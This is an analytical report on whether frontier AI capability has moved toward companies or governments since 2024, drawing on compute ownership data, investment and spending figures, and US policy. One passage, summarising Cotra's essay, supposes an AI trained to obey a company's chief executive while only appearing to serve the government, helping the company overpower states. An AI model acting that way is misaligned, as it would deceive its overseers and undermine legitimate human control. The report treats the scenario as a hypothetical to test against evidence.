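# Has frontier AI capability moved toward firms or toward states since 2024?

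## Firms, states and expectations at the end of 2024

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Private companies make these models. At the end of 2024, the leading developers were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, with several Chinese companies some way behind. Governments paid for research, bought AI services and wrote rules, but no government had publicly trained a model that matched the companies' best.

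Many people who followed the subject expected states to stop leaving frontier AI to start-ups, because it looked likely to matter a great deal for war and intelligence. Much of the news from January 2025 onward suggested otherwise. President Donald Trump revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI, private investors announced a very large data-centre venture called Stargate, and the US government withdrew a rule on chip exports. How much these events shifted capability between firms and states depends on what each held beforehand.

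### What a frontier model takes

A model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Developers set them in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips process a huge amount of data for weeks or months and gradually adjust the numbers until the model performs well. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power ("compute" for short) can run the model. To train a model, a developer needs chips, electricity, money, researchers and data.

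Chips are usually the largest cost of developing a frontier model. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks down the development costs of four large models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Computing hardware made up 47–64% of the total, research staff 29–49% (including equity) and energy 2–6%.

These figures include only the part of the hardware's value that a project uses up. They are based on the assumption that AI chips lose about 28% of their value in a year as better ones come out, so a three-month run uses up roughly 8% of what a cluster of chips is worth at the start. By this measure GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million, while the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. A government that wanted to own the hardware for such a model would have had to spend roughly $800 million, while a developer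 renting the chips would have paid perhaps $80 million. Both costs were rising fast. The cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and at that rate the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought developers would reach that level in 2024.

Companies designed the chips and owned most of them. Five of the firms with the largest data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Some of the best-known developers owned hardly any compute. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI rented its compute from Microsoft, and Anthropic rented from Amazon and Google.

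Governments had more influence over electricity. It is a small part of the cost, but a data centre needs a grid connection, and the power plants and transmission lines that supply it need permits.

Far more of the money for AI was private than public. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of US private investment in AI in 2024. The comparison is loose, since it leaves out military research and compares a research budget with investment of every kind. But the private figure is more than thirty times the federal one, so it would still be larger after substantial corrections. The hardware behind GPT-4 alone cost about a quarter of that federal budget.

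Researchers worked mostly for the companies too. Cottier and colleagues estimated that a researcher typically cost about $330,000 a year, including shares and overheads, and up to $690,000 near the top of their range. Many of the American industry's scientists and engineers had come from abroad and needed visas, which the US government controlled. Developers collected most of their data themselves, from the public web, from publishers who sold licences and from people they paid to write and grade examples.

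### Possession, access and legal control

In 2024, OpenAI trained its models in the United States on chips that Microsoft owned, and the US government decided where such chips could be exported. These are different forms of control, so it helps to have a separate term for each.

- **Possession** is owning or directly operating the chips, weights and staff that it takes to build or run frontier AI.
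- **Access** is being able to use a model or rented compute that someone else possesses, on that party's terms.
- **Legal control** is the power to forbid, require or condition what the possessor does, without possessing the system.

With a rental car, ownership, use and the power to forbid use belong to different parties. The rental company owns the car but has no say over whether it is legally fit for the road. The customer can use it until Sunday, within the terms of the contract. The vehicle inspector neither owns the car nor has the key, but can order it off the road before then.

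A ministry that subscribes to an AI model is a customer. Even if the service is excellent, the supplier may change the model or end the contract. An official who grants or refuses export licences for chips acts as an inspector. A single organisation can also hold different inputs in different ways. OpenAI possessed its weights and employed its researchers, but it had access to compute without possessing it.

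A car inspector knows what a worn brake looks like, but Segal argues that the leading AI labs understand the technology they are building better than regulators do, which leaves governments open to surprise. This weakens legal control, because officials may not know when to use their power to forbid something. Information about what companies are building therefore matters almost as much as the power to stop them.

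### What people expected in 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently worked at OpenAI, made the best-known forecast of a state takeover in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the full range of human mental work. He expected superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to follow soon after.

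In his scenario, models would keep improving in obvious leaps. A scare would follow, perhaps over an AI that helped novices make biological weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs. Around 2026 or 2027, officials would start to ask whether the United States needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. Congress would fund it, the labs would "voluntarily" merge their efforts, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

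His first reason was security. He doubted that any company could keep its weights from a determined Chinese intelligence service without help from American intelligence agencies, including strict vetting of staff and physical protection of data centres. He also thought it intolerable for a chief executive to have sole command of what might be the most powerful weapon in existence, when elected governments had centuries of practice in keeping armed force in check. Finally, he expected competition to push companies past safety problems that called for a pause, while events moved too quickly for ordinary regulation. He was not confident that a government project would be competent, but he thought relying on private companies would be worse.

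Most of this explains why a government should want control, but Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction, which he supported less well. He relied largely on two precedents. In early 2020, US officials played down Covid for weeks and then shut down much of the country. With the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and an American committee did nothing for months about a British finding that a bomb was coming, before the full effort began in December 1941. The government eventually acted in both cases, but cases in which it never did would not come to mind so easily. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, questioned an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that AGI was so close.

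Aschenbrenner thought the project could go ahead without outright nationalisation. He compared it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and the government. Firms could keep a good deal of possession under such a scheme, as long as the government had command. An ordinary contract for the use of a model would fall well short of that, because the company would still decide what to train and when to release it.

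Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, put a similar idea first among the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report, which all 12 commissioners approved, urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. For this program, it recommended authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, funding for those contracts, and a "DX rating" for AI supplies. A DX rating is the highest priority in a system that lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers.

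The commissioners were concerned about China because they believed that whichever country led in technologies with a first-mover advantage would tip the balance of power in its favour. They said the United States was ahead in advanced chips, compute and models, so their case rested on how fast China was moving and how little warning there might be. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that Americans should expect a Chinese surprise at any time and should not count on the intelligence agencies to foresee it. When asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the US government had the capability than China's. But he also said the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies, and noted that the Manhattan Project had relied on contracts too. Unless those contracts gave the government the weights, or command over their use, the government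 would have been a customer of the companies that held the capability.

By early December 2026 neither the forecast nor the recommendation had been realised. Congress had not created a Manhattan-style programme, and the leading labs were still separate, competing companies. The language did catch on, however. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) recounts that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Yet in September 2026 Gibbons compared the heads of AI companies, who still decided when to release their models, to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons. *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* (Collins, 2025) describes the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, as a federal programme for using AI in scientific research. The military became a customer of AI companies, announcing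 agreements with eight of them in May 2026 to put their products on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists these agreements among the president's achievements.

Aschenbrenner's dates have not passed, however, and he expected officials to act late and then suddenly. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology and commissioned a study of the risks. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its first official meeting did not consider any new laws or rules. The force is far from a government project to build AGI, but it looks rather like the anxious period that Aschenbrenner described as coming before one.

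### What Washington had in hand in January 2025

The Biden administration left three main policies on frontier AI. The executive order of October 2023 directed agencies across the federal government to work on AI and required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. The national security memorandum of October 2024 told military and intelligence agencies how to adopt AI and help protect the companies that make it. The chip export rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025 to take effect later that year, would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world.

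The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the best official record of how the government saw its own position in AI. In it, President Joe Biden recalled that national security agencies had pioneered radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion, but conceded that the latest shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government" and that the private sector held much of the compute and expertise behind it.

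Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for companies that volunteered to let the government test their models before and after release. He told the defence, energy and intelligence agencies to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they planned new computing facilities, and gave the Energy Department 180 days to start a pilot project on training at frontier scale. He also addressed faster permits for data centres and power lines, easier entry for foreign specialists, and foreign spying. These measures let officials learn more about frontier models and use them more widely, but gave them no power to stop a company from releasing one.

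Trump rescinded the memorandum in June 2026 and replaced it with his own. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and allows them to build their own where a commercial product does not suit the mission or its security needs. It also requires them to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can, without government approval, switch off or alter a system that troops depend on. The two presidents disagreed about much of AI policy, but both planned on the assumption that the best models would come from companies.

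All three of Biden's instruments could be reversed quickly. A new president could revoke the order and the memorandum without Congress, and the Commerce Department could withdraw its own rule. Congress had passed no law that gave the government comparable powers over frontier models. Which of possession, access and legal control has moved since January 2025, and has it moved toward firms or toward states?

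## How to tell a transfer of resources from a statement of policy

A president can revoke an order by signing a page. A company needs a year or more to build a large data centre. Newspapers may report both as a shift of power toward the technology industry, but the signature only changes what companies have to do, while the data centre changes what they are able to do. Four questions help to tell such events apart:

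- What did each side hold before, and what did it hold afterwards?
- Has someone announced the thing, ordered it, funded it, delivered it or put it to use?
- Who can reverse it, and how fast?
- Would it have happened anyway?

When a country repeals a rule requiring AI companies to tell the government about their largest training runs, officials lose a legal power and a source of information. Legal control has moved toward firms, but the same people still hold the chips and the model weights. That may change later if the rule had been discouraging companies from building something, but this would need separate evidence. When a ministry subscribes to a model, both sides gain resources, because the ministry gets access and the company gets money that it can spend on chips. Someone who looks only at the ministry will miss the company's gain and conclude that capability is moving toward the state.

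How long a change lasts depends on who can undo it. Biden's order and chip rule were easy to reverse, while changing a law takes a vote in the legislature. Physical changes are harder to undo. A rival may need years to match a large data centre, although the owner's advantage fades as the chips age. The theft of model weights is an extreme case, because no court can be sure of recovering every copy.

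Yearly totals cannot show how much of the growth in private AI investment came from Trump's policies. According to Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics, private investment in American AI companies had already risen by 50.7% in 2024, to $109.1 billion. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the figure for 2025, Trump's first year back in office, at $285.9 billion. If investment had kept growing at the 2024 rate, it would have reached about $164 billion, so the earlier trend would account for roughly $55 billion of the $177 billion increase. Trump's policies may explain some of the rest, but so may better models and rising revenue.

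### A one-gigawatt site, mostly on paper

A company might announce a one-gigawatt data centre that will cost $40 billion and hold a million H100-equivalents, meaning AI chips with the combined computing power of a million Nvidia H100s. (Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates this by dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as 2.3 million.) Eighteen months later, the company might have raised half the money, built a quarter of the site and switched on a tenth of it.

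| Stage | Figure | What the figure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 gigawatt, $40 billion | The company intends to build this much |
| Financed | $20 billion | Investors and lenders have committed money to half of it |
| Built | 250 megawatts | There is room and power for 250,000 H100-equivalents |
| Operating | 100 megawatts | Someone can use 100,000 H100-equivalents today |

A journalist could accurately report any of these figures in a headline, although the largest is ten times the smallest. Only the 100 megawatts add to anyone's capability now. The other figures are evidence about future capability, and the investment is better evidence than the announcement because investors lose money if they are wrong.

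The same site can also appear in several sets of statistics, and citing them as separate signs of growth counts it more than once. The company's accounts show perhaps $10 billion of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets), chip-market analysts count 250,000 H100-equivalents sold, and a list of planned projects includes the full gigawatt.

Even chip counts can include chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI bases most of its estimates on chipmakers' revenue, and notes that chipmakers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. Installing the chips and getting them running can then take weeks or months. Power figures also need care, because a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

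Suppose that outside investors own part of the site, a cloud company runs the chips and an AI lab rents them. Epoch AI tracks ownership rather than use, so it would credit the compute to the cloud company, which has possession of the chips. The lab, which has only access, would be credited with none, even though it may be the only one of the three that can train a frontier model.

If the government supplied land and a quick permit, it still has no more compute than before, though it may have some bargaining power while the company needs permits for the remaining 750 megawatts. Lenders who lose confidence could stop the rest of the project within weeks, but the working part would remain. If the company would otherwise have opened 60 megawatts somewhere else, the project has so far added only 40 megawatts.

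### Levels, shares and growth rates

If a ministry that owns 1,000 AI chips buys 2,000 more in a year when a company goes from one million to two million, the ministry's stock triples while the company's only doubles. The ministry's share of their combined total rises from 0.10% to 0.15%, but the gap between them grows from 999,000 chips to 1,997,000. The statement "Government compute grows faster than industry's" would be true, but it would mislead most readers. The total number of chips matters most for training a frontier model, because a developer needs a great many at once.

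Federal research money shows a similar divergence, though here the amount rose while the share fell. The figures in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) add up to about $3.9 billion for AI research in fiscal year 2024 and an estimated $4.2 billion in 2025, a rise of 7%. But private investment grew so much faster that the federal share of the combined total fell from about 3.5% to 1.4%.

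Growth rates are least informative when the starting point is low. GZERO Media's *The AI military-industrial complex is here* (2024) cites a Brookings Institution analysis which found that AI-related federal contracts rose from $355 million in the year to August 2022 to $4.6 billion in the year to August 2023. This thirteenfold increase mostly reflects how small the initial amount was. Contracts also pay suppliers, so the same money that gives the government more access to AI capability can help firms possess more of it.

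### Where the $3.3 billion and the $109 billion come from

Segal's comparison of federal research money with private investment runs into several of these problems.

Segal's federal figure matches the $3,316.1 million in the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024). President Biden requested that amount from Congress, so it is a statement of policy, although Segal writes that Washington "invested" it. The $4.2 billion estimate is a better measure of a transfer of resources because the Council based it on money that Congress had approved.

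Part of the gap between the two may come from labelling. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* predicted that non-defence agencies would end up with less than Biden had requested. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation did end up with less for computing research as a whole, but both reported more spending on AI research than he had requested. NIH reported about $1,265 million, compared with $1,117 million in the request. Either the agencies moved money toward AI or they began to describe more of their work as AI.

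NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, calls the figure "nondefense", but about $676 million of the request was for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the armed services and other defence bodies. A third of the total was for NIH, the health research agency. One item that did concern frontier models was an extra $30 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration, partly to set up compute for testing advanced AI systems from industry.

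The $109 billion is Kariuki's figure for 2024. The data company Quid searched company descriptions and websites for terms such as "AI" and "machine learning", and added up private sales of new shares or debt. "Private" describes the sales, and the buyers can include governments. The index includes start-ups that had raised more than $1.5 million, among them makers of drones, insurance software and farm technology. US companies in generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, received $29.0 billion.

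In another respect, the private figure is too small, because it leaves out what Google and Microsoft spend on data centres from their own profits. That spending is capital expenditure, not start-up fundraising. Some of the money may also return to the investor and be counted twice. Amazon announced another $4 billion for Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic rents compute from Amazon. Amazon could put that rent towards chips, which a different set of statistics would count again.

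A stricter test than Segal's compares all federal agency funding for AI research in fiscal 2024, including medical and military work, with private investment in generative AI start-ups alone. The private investment is still about seven times as large. It is more than three times as large even if the federal total includes the $4.6 billion of contracts from the Brookings analysis, which come from an earlier year.

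The exact ratio therefore means little, but it is safe to conclude that American companies had far more money for AI than federal research agencies did. That conclusion does not extend to China, where state-backed guidance funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI. Funding ratios also cannot show whether a company or its government would be in control if the two disagreed.

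### Does a power count if nobody has used it?

The political analyst Ian Bremmer argues in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that a few technology companies have become rivals of states. His first example is the war in Ukraine, where Elon Musk's SpaceX kept the country online with its Starlink satellites in 2022. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind. Bremmer thinks AI has widened the companies' lead, because only a few of them have the data, compute and staff to build advanced systems, and governments write rules too slowly to keep up.

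The Starlink story is weaker evidence than it looks. Ukraine had no legal power over an American company. The United States did, but Bremmer describes a failed attempt to persuade Musk, not an order he defied. Bremmer's position is also more mixed than his examples. In 2021, in a passage in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*, he wrote that companies "face constraints on their power to act". He now thinks governments have taken back a good deal of control through chip export bans and industrial policy, and he expects a "messy hybrid" of corporate and state power.

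Segal thinks companies' reach has become comparable to countries' "in some respects". A company could, for instance, cut off a weaker state's access to models or compute in a tax dispute. That is plausible if the state has no supplier of its own, but it does not show that a company could defy the government of the country it operates from.

*Could a company overpower nations?*, an essay by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026), makes the best argument that one could. The leading labs are now within a few months of one another, but if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in capability. The leading company might then keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the US military. Or it might sell the system to the police and the army, which would have nothing else good enough to protect them from it. If the company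 had trained the system to obey its chief executive, the government would be relying on AI that only appeared to serve it.

If that happened, the government could no longer enforce its legal powers. But Cotra's conclusion depends on progress being very fast and on one company being ahead at the right moment. Her remedies also assume that governments can still act beforehand. She would require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with an outside body checking that they comply.

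The opposing view is that a state does not need to own AI companies if it can compel them or seize their assets. The companies' staff, offices and many of their data centres are in places where a government controls the police and the courts. A government may even benefit from waiting, because investors pay for hardware that loses more than a quarter of its value each year, and officials can intervene once they know which lab has succeeded. China shows that a state can have command without ownership, since companies build the technology there but Segal considers the Communist Party firmly in charge of strategy. One reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering a state, and was also worried about nationalisation.

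A government may, however, be unable in practice to use powers it has in law. Bradford (2026), in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, attributes governments' reluctance to rein in technology companies to their dependence on them for economic growth and national security. If she is right, a government's power over a company can shrink without any change in the law, because growing dependence makes that power harder to use. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an essay in *International Organization*, describes export controls and bans on foreign platforms as states' response to AI firms whose authority lies outside their control. On that reading, a burst of government activity may be a sign that states are weak relative to these firms.

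A government's unused power to block a release deserves more weight than an unused power to take over a frontier lab, because blocking a release takes an order that the company obeys, while running a lab takes researchers who are willing to stay. A government that seized the chips and weights would have a working model on the first day, but it might fall behind within months if the people who knew how to build the next one had left. Neither power counts for much if officials learn too late that there is a release to block.

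The two views usually predict the same thing. A company that does what its government wants may be obeying or may simply agree, and a government that issues no orders may be satisfied or may be afraid to issue them. We can tell the views apart only when the government demands something that the company has strong reasons to refuse. If power depends on possessing the technology, we should expect the government to back down, settle on the company's terms or quietly exempt the products it relies on. If being able to compel the company is enough, we should expect the company to give way within weeks and the government to end up with a system that still works and keeps improving. Concessions that a company makes to avoid an order would also be evidence of state power.

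The Pentagon's move to label Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 is a conflict of roughly this kind. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) reports that the company promised to fight the move in court. Segal notes that US forces were using Anthropic's model in operations in Iran while the Pentagon was punishing the company.

Cotra's scenario needs a different test, because by the time of an open conflict it would be too late. The test is how long a company uses a new model internally before any official can examine it. A delay of a few weeks would leave the government time to use its powers. If the delay grew to many months while AI was speeding up research, those powers would be losing value, even if Congress had not changed the law.

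## Who owns AI computing power and who pays for it

Chips are easier to count than most other things a frontier developer needs, because only a few companies sell them, those companies publish their revenue, and very large data centres are hard to hide. Estimates of who owns the world's computing power are therefore the most direct evidence of who holds frontier AI capability, although they depend on how researchers classify owners and on what owners choose to disclose.

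### Public and private supercomputers, 2019 to 2025

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, traced ownership back to 2019. Nobody keeps a complete register of these machines, so they searched the web for phrases such as "GPU cluster" in successive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract names and chip counts from the results, and checked the candidates by hand. They included a machine if it was on one campus, used chips suited to AI, and had at least 1% of the computing power of the largest such machine at the time it started up. About 500 machines from 2019 onward met these criteria. The ownership shares cover 470 machines, after the researchers left out doubtful entries and added some older machines.

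They sorted the owners into three classes:

- **Private:** a company owns the machine.
- **Public:** a government body or a university owns it.
- **Mixed:** owners from both sectors share it, or a government paid more than 25% of the cost of a private project.

Companies' share of the total computing power rose from just under 40% at the start of 2019 to about 80% in March 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and mixed projects made up the rest.

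The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's, and one very large addition could change the shares noticeably. Pilz and colleagues still consider the shift to companies robust because it is large and appears throughout the dataset. They also think governments publish more about their machines than companies do, which would put the true public share below 15%.

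The true public share could be far below the dataset's 15%. If the dataset covers half of all public computing power but only 12% of the rest, then for every 100 units it records, the 15 public units represent 30 real ones and the other 85 represent about 708. The public share would then be about 4%. Counting secret military and intelligence machines would raise that figure, by an amount that outsiders cannot estimate.

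The shares also leave out the computing power that public institutions rent. Pilz and colleagues point out that most academic researchers cannot afford to rent more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, so cloud access makes up little of the difference at the scale frontier training needs.

### Working through the growth rates

Epoch AI, which maintains the dataset, gives growth rates for the same period. Total private capacity grew 2.7 times a year and total public capacity 1.8 times. The ratio of private to public capacity therefore grew by 2.7 ÷ 1.8, or 1.5 times a year. If it started at 40 to 60, it would have changed as follows:

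| Start of year | Private capacity per unit of public capacity | Private share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 2021 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 2023 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 2024 | 5.1 | 84% |
| 2025 | 7.6 | 88% |

The reported private share for 2025 is 80%, lower than this calculation gives, partly because the calculation ignores mixed projects. If we leave them out of the reported figures too, the private share is 80 out of 95, or 84%. Rounding could explain most of the remaining gap. Growth rates of 2.65 and 1.85 would round to the published ones but give a share of 85%, while 2.75 and 1.75 would give 91%. The share also depends on how computing speed is measured. Pilz and colleagues measured it in 16-bit arithmetic, a number format common in AI training. When they instead counted each machine at its fastest format, they found a private share of about 85%.

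In this simple model, about nine-tenths of the rise in the private share comes before 2024, partly because a share already above 80% has little room left to grow. In the final year the private share rises by only five points, but the public share falls from 16% to 12%, a loss of more than a quarter. The ratio in the second column shows the pace better, though the model is built so that this ratio grows as fast in 2024 as it did in 2019.

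Companies overtook governments in total computing power before they had the largest single machine, which matters more for frontier training. In June 2019 the leading machine in the dataset was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory, with about 3,500 H100-equivalents. Another Oak Ridge machine, Frontier, still led in June 2023 with about 14,600. By June 2024 Meta had one with about 24,600, and in March 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was running Colossus, with 200,000. The largest known public machine then, El Capitan at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had 22% of Colossus's computing power.

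Public capacity grew 1.8 times a year, or about 34-fold in six years, but its share fell because private capacity grew almost 390-fold. Pilz and colleagues attribute the difference to how the machines were used. Public laboratories built theirs for scientific research and usually needed only a few. Companies found that AI products made money, which attracted investment in more chips, and they needed dozens of machines to serve users as well as train models. The public supercomputers Frontier and El Capitan cost about $600 million each, while the privately owned Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion.

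The data end on 1 March 2025, less than six weeks after Trump took office, so his policies cannot explain the private sector's dominance. They could have strengthened it afterwards.

### Concentration among companies since 2024

Epoch AI's later ownership figures cover the right period but have no category for governments. Its researchers estimate how many of the chips sold went to each buyer. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, regularly discloses what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the researchers combine these disclosures with analysts' estimates for each customer, then check whether the results are plausible given each company's spending.

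Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Its earlier estimate showed a rise from about 60% to about two-thirds, so the size of the increase is more certain than the exact share.

The five companies' eight-point gain shows that ownership of compute has become more concentrated, but not whether governments lost share. If governments owned 5% of the world's compute in both years, the gain came entirely at the expense of other companies. The public share could also have fallen, or even risen a little while smaller cloud firms lost ground. The concentration matters for competition and perhaps for regulation, since a government may find it easier to regulate five owners than fifty.

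The estimates still set an upper limit on what governments can own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, though Epoch AI warns that this category groups buyers by country and does not mean state ownership. xAI had roughly another 3%. That leaves about a fifth for everyone else, including specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave, thousands of ordinary businesses and every government outside China. Governments must therefore own much less than a fifth.

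Governments' share has probably kept falling. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. Governments would have had to almost triple their purchases to keep the same share of those shipments, and the new American machines described below were not due to open until 2026 at the earliest. The big five may not keep gaining, though, because Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to them in the quarter to January 2026.

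Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total of about 20 million. Much of this compute has little to do with frontier models. Google and Meta use some of theirs to choose advertisements and videos, and cloud companies rent chips to all kinds of customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Together, these five developers used about 30% of the world's compute. The figures have wide margins of error (DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), but they show roughly how much compute a government would need to operate at the same scale.

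### What the companies spend

Charles Fitzgerald, an investor who has tracked the industry's spending for years, found in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had capital expenditure of more than $210 billion from July to September 2026. That was 84% of what they spent in all of 2024, so the 2024 total was about $250 billion.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 2025 figures for three of the four companies and notes that Amazon spent more than any of them. The 2026 figures below are the full-year forecasts the companies gave investors in October, as compiled by Fitzgerald.

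| Company | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | more than $110 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | about $90 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | about $110 billion | $170 billion |
| Total | more than $380 billion | $720–740 billion |

Oracle, the fifth hyperscaler, spent about $35 billion in the year to November 2025, up from about $11 billion in 2024.

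By the end of September 2026, the four companies had spent more than $515 billion, about 70% of what they expected to spend that year. Their forecasts for the year had risen by at least $80 billion since January. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

None of the companies reports how much of its capital expenditure is for AI. Amazon's total includes warehouses. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion (65%) of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026, and some of that division's customers don't use AI. Epoch AI estimates that purchases from Nvidia made up about 30% of capital expenditure at Microsoft and Meta in 2024. This is a minimum for AI's share, since the chips also need buildings, cooling, networks and power.

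If none of the $250 billion that the companies spent in 2024 was for AI, and their non-AI spending has stayed at that level since, about $480 billion would be left for AI in 2026. This estimate is cautious because a good part of the 2024 spending was already for AI, but it could be too high if Amazon has been building warehouses much faster.

The companies pay for this from their own businesses, but the spending is using up their cash. The four companies' free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter, so they had to draw on savings or outside finance. If investors lost confidence, the next round of building could slow, but Google would find it hard to stop quickly because it has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

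### The Genesis Mission's money

The main public programme in the United States is Trump's Genesis Mission for AI in science. It had no defined budget when he announced it in November 2025, according to Scientific American. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) put federal commitments at more than $5 billion, with more than 15 agencies to contribute research awards, datasets and facilities. The four companies spent $5 billion every two or three days in the third quarter of 2026. The Genesis money was for science in general, with only part going to compute.

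Recipients had received much less than $5 billion by then. The Energy Department, which runs the programme, awarded about $320 million in December 2025. In July 2026 it chose 278 research projects to receive more than $250 million from its own budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Pentagon told the same meeting that it was "on track" to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and more than $1.3 billion from a later budget.

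It is also doubtful how much of the money was new. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, argues that the Energy Department relabelled existing research money. The December awards included $79 million for SciDAC, a long-running scientific computing programme, and $16 million for the DIII-D fusion experiment. He understands that the money for the 278 projects came from other offices' research budgets, and that those offices then had to compete to get it back.

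The think tank IFP is more sympathetic to Genesis but describes its funding similarly. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* traces most of the money to the department's regular budget and some to a 2025 budget law, which provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the agency in charge of nuclear weapons. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, writes that Darío Gil, the official who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. If existing research were merely relabelled, it could still be valuable, but the government would have bought little that it would not have bought anyway.

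Trump asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 funding for a new Energy Department office that would support Genesis and build AI supercomputers. IFP reported in mid-2026 that the House had signalled it would leave the money out and the Senate had not decided.

Companies and other partners promised more than the Energy Department was paying for the 278 projects. In July, the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million of partner commitments, some of which may be in kind. Google offered $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for their models. Microsoft's $60 million contribution consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years and $20 million of engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Government scientists can use more compute until the credits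 run out, but Google and Microsoft still own the chips.

### Who owns the new government machines

The Energy Department has also announced several new supercomputers. The first to open under Genesis was Lux, at Oak Ridge. *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live in November 2026. Lux has more than 4,000 AMD chips. OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that operates it, gives its speed as 20 exaflops (20 billion billion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 performs about 2 million billion operations a second, so Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, or 0.05% of the world's compute at the end of 2025.

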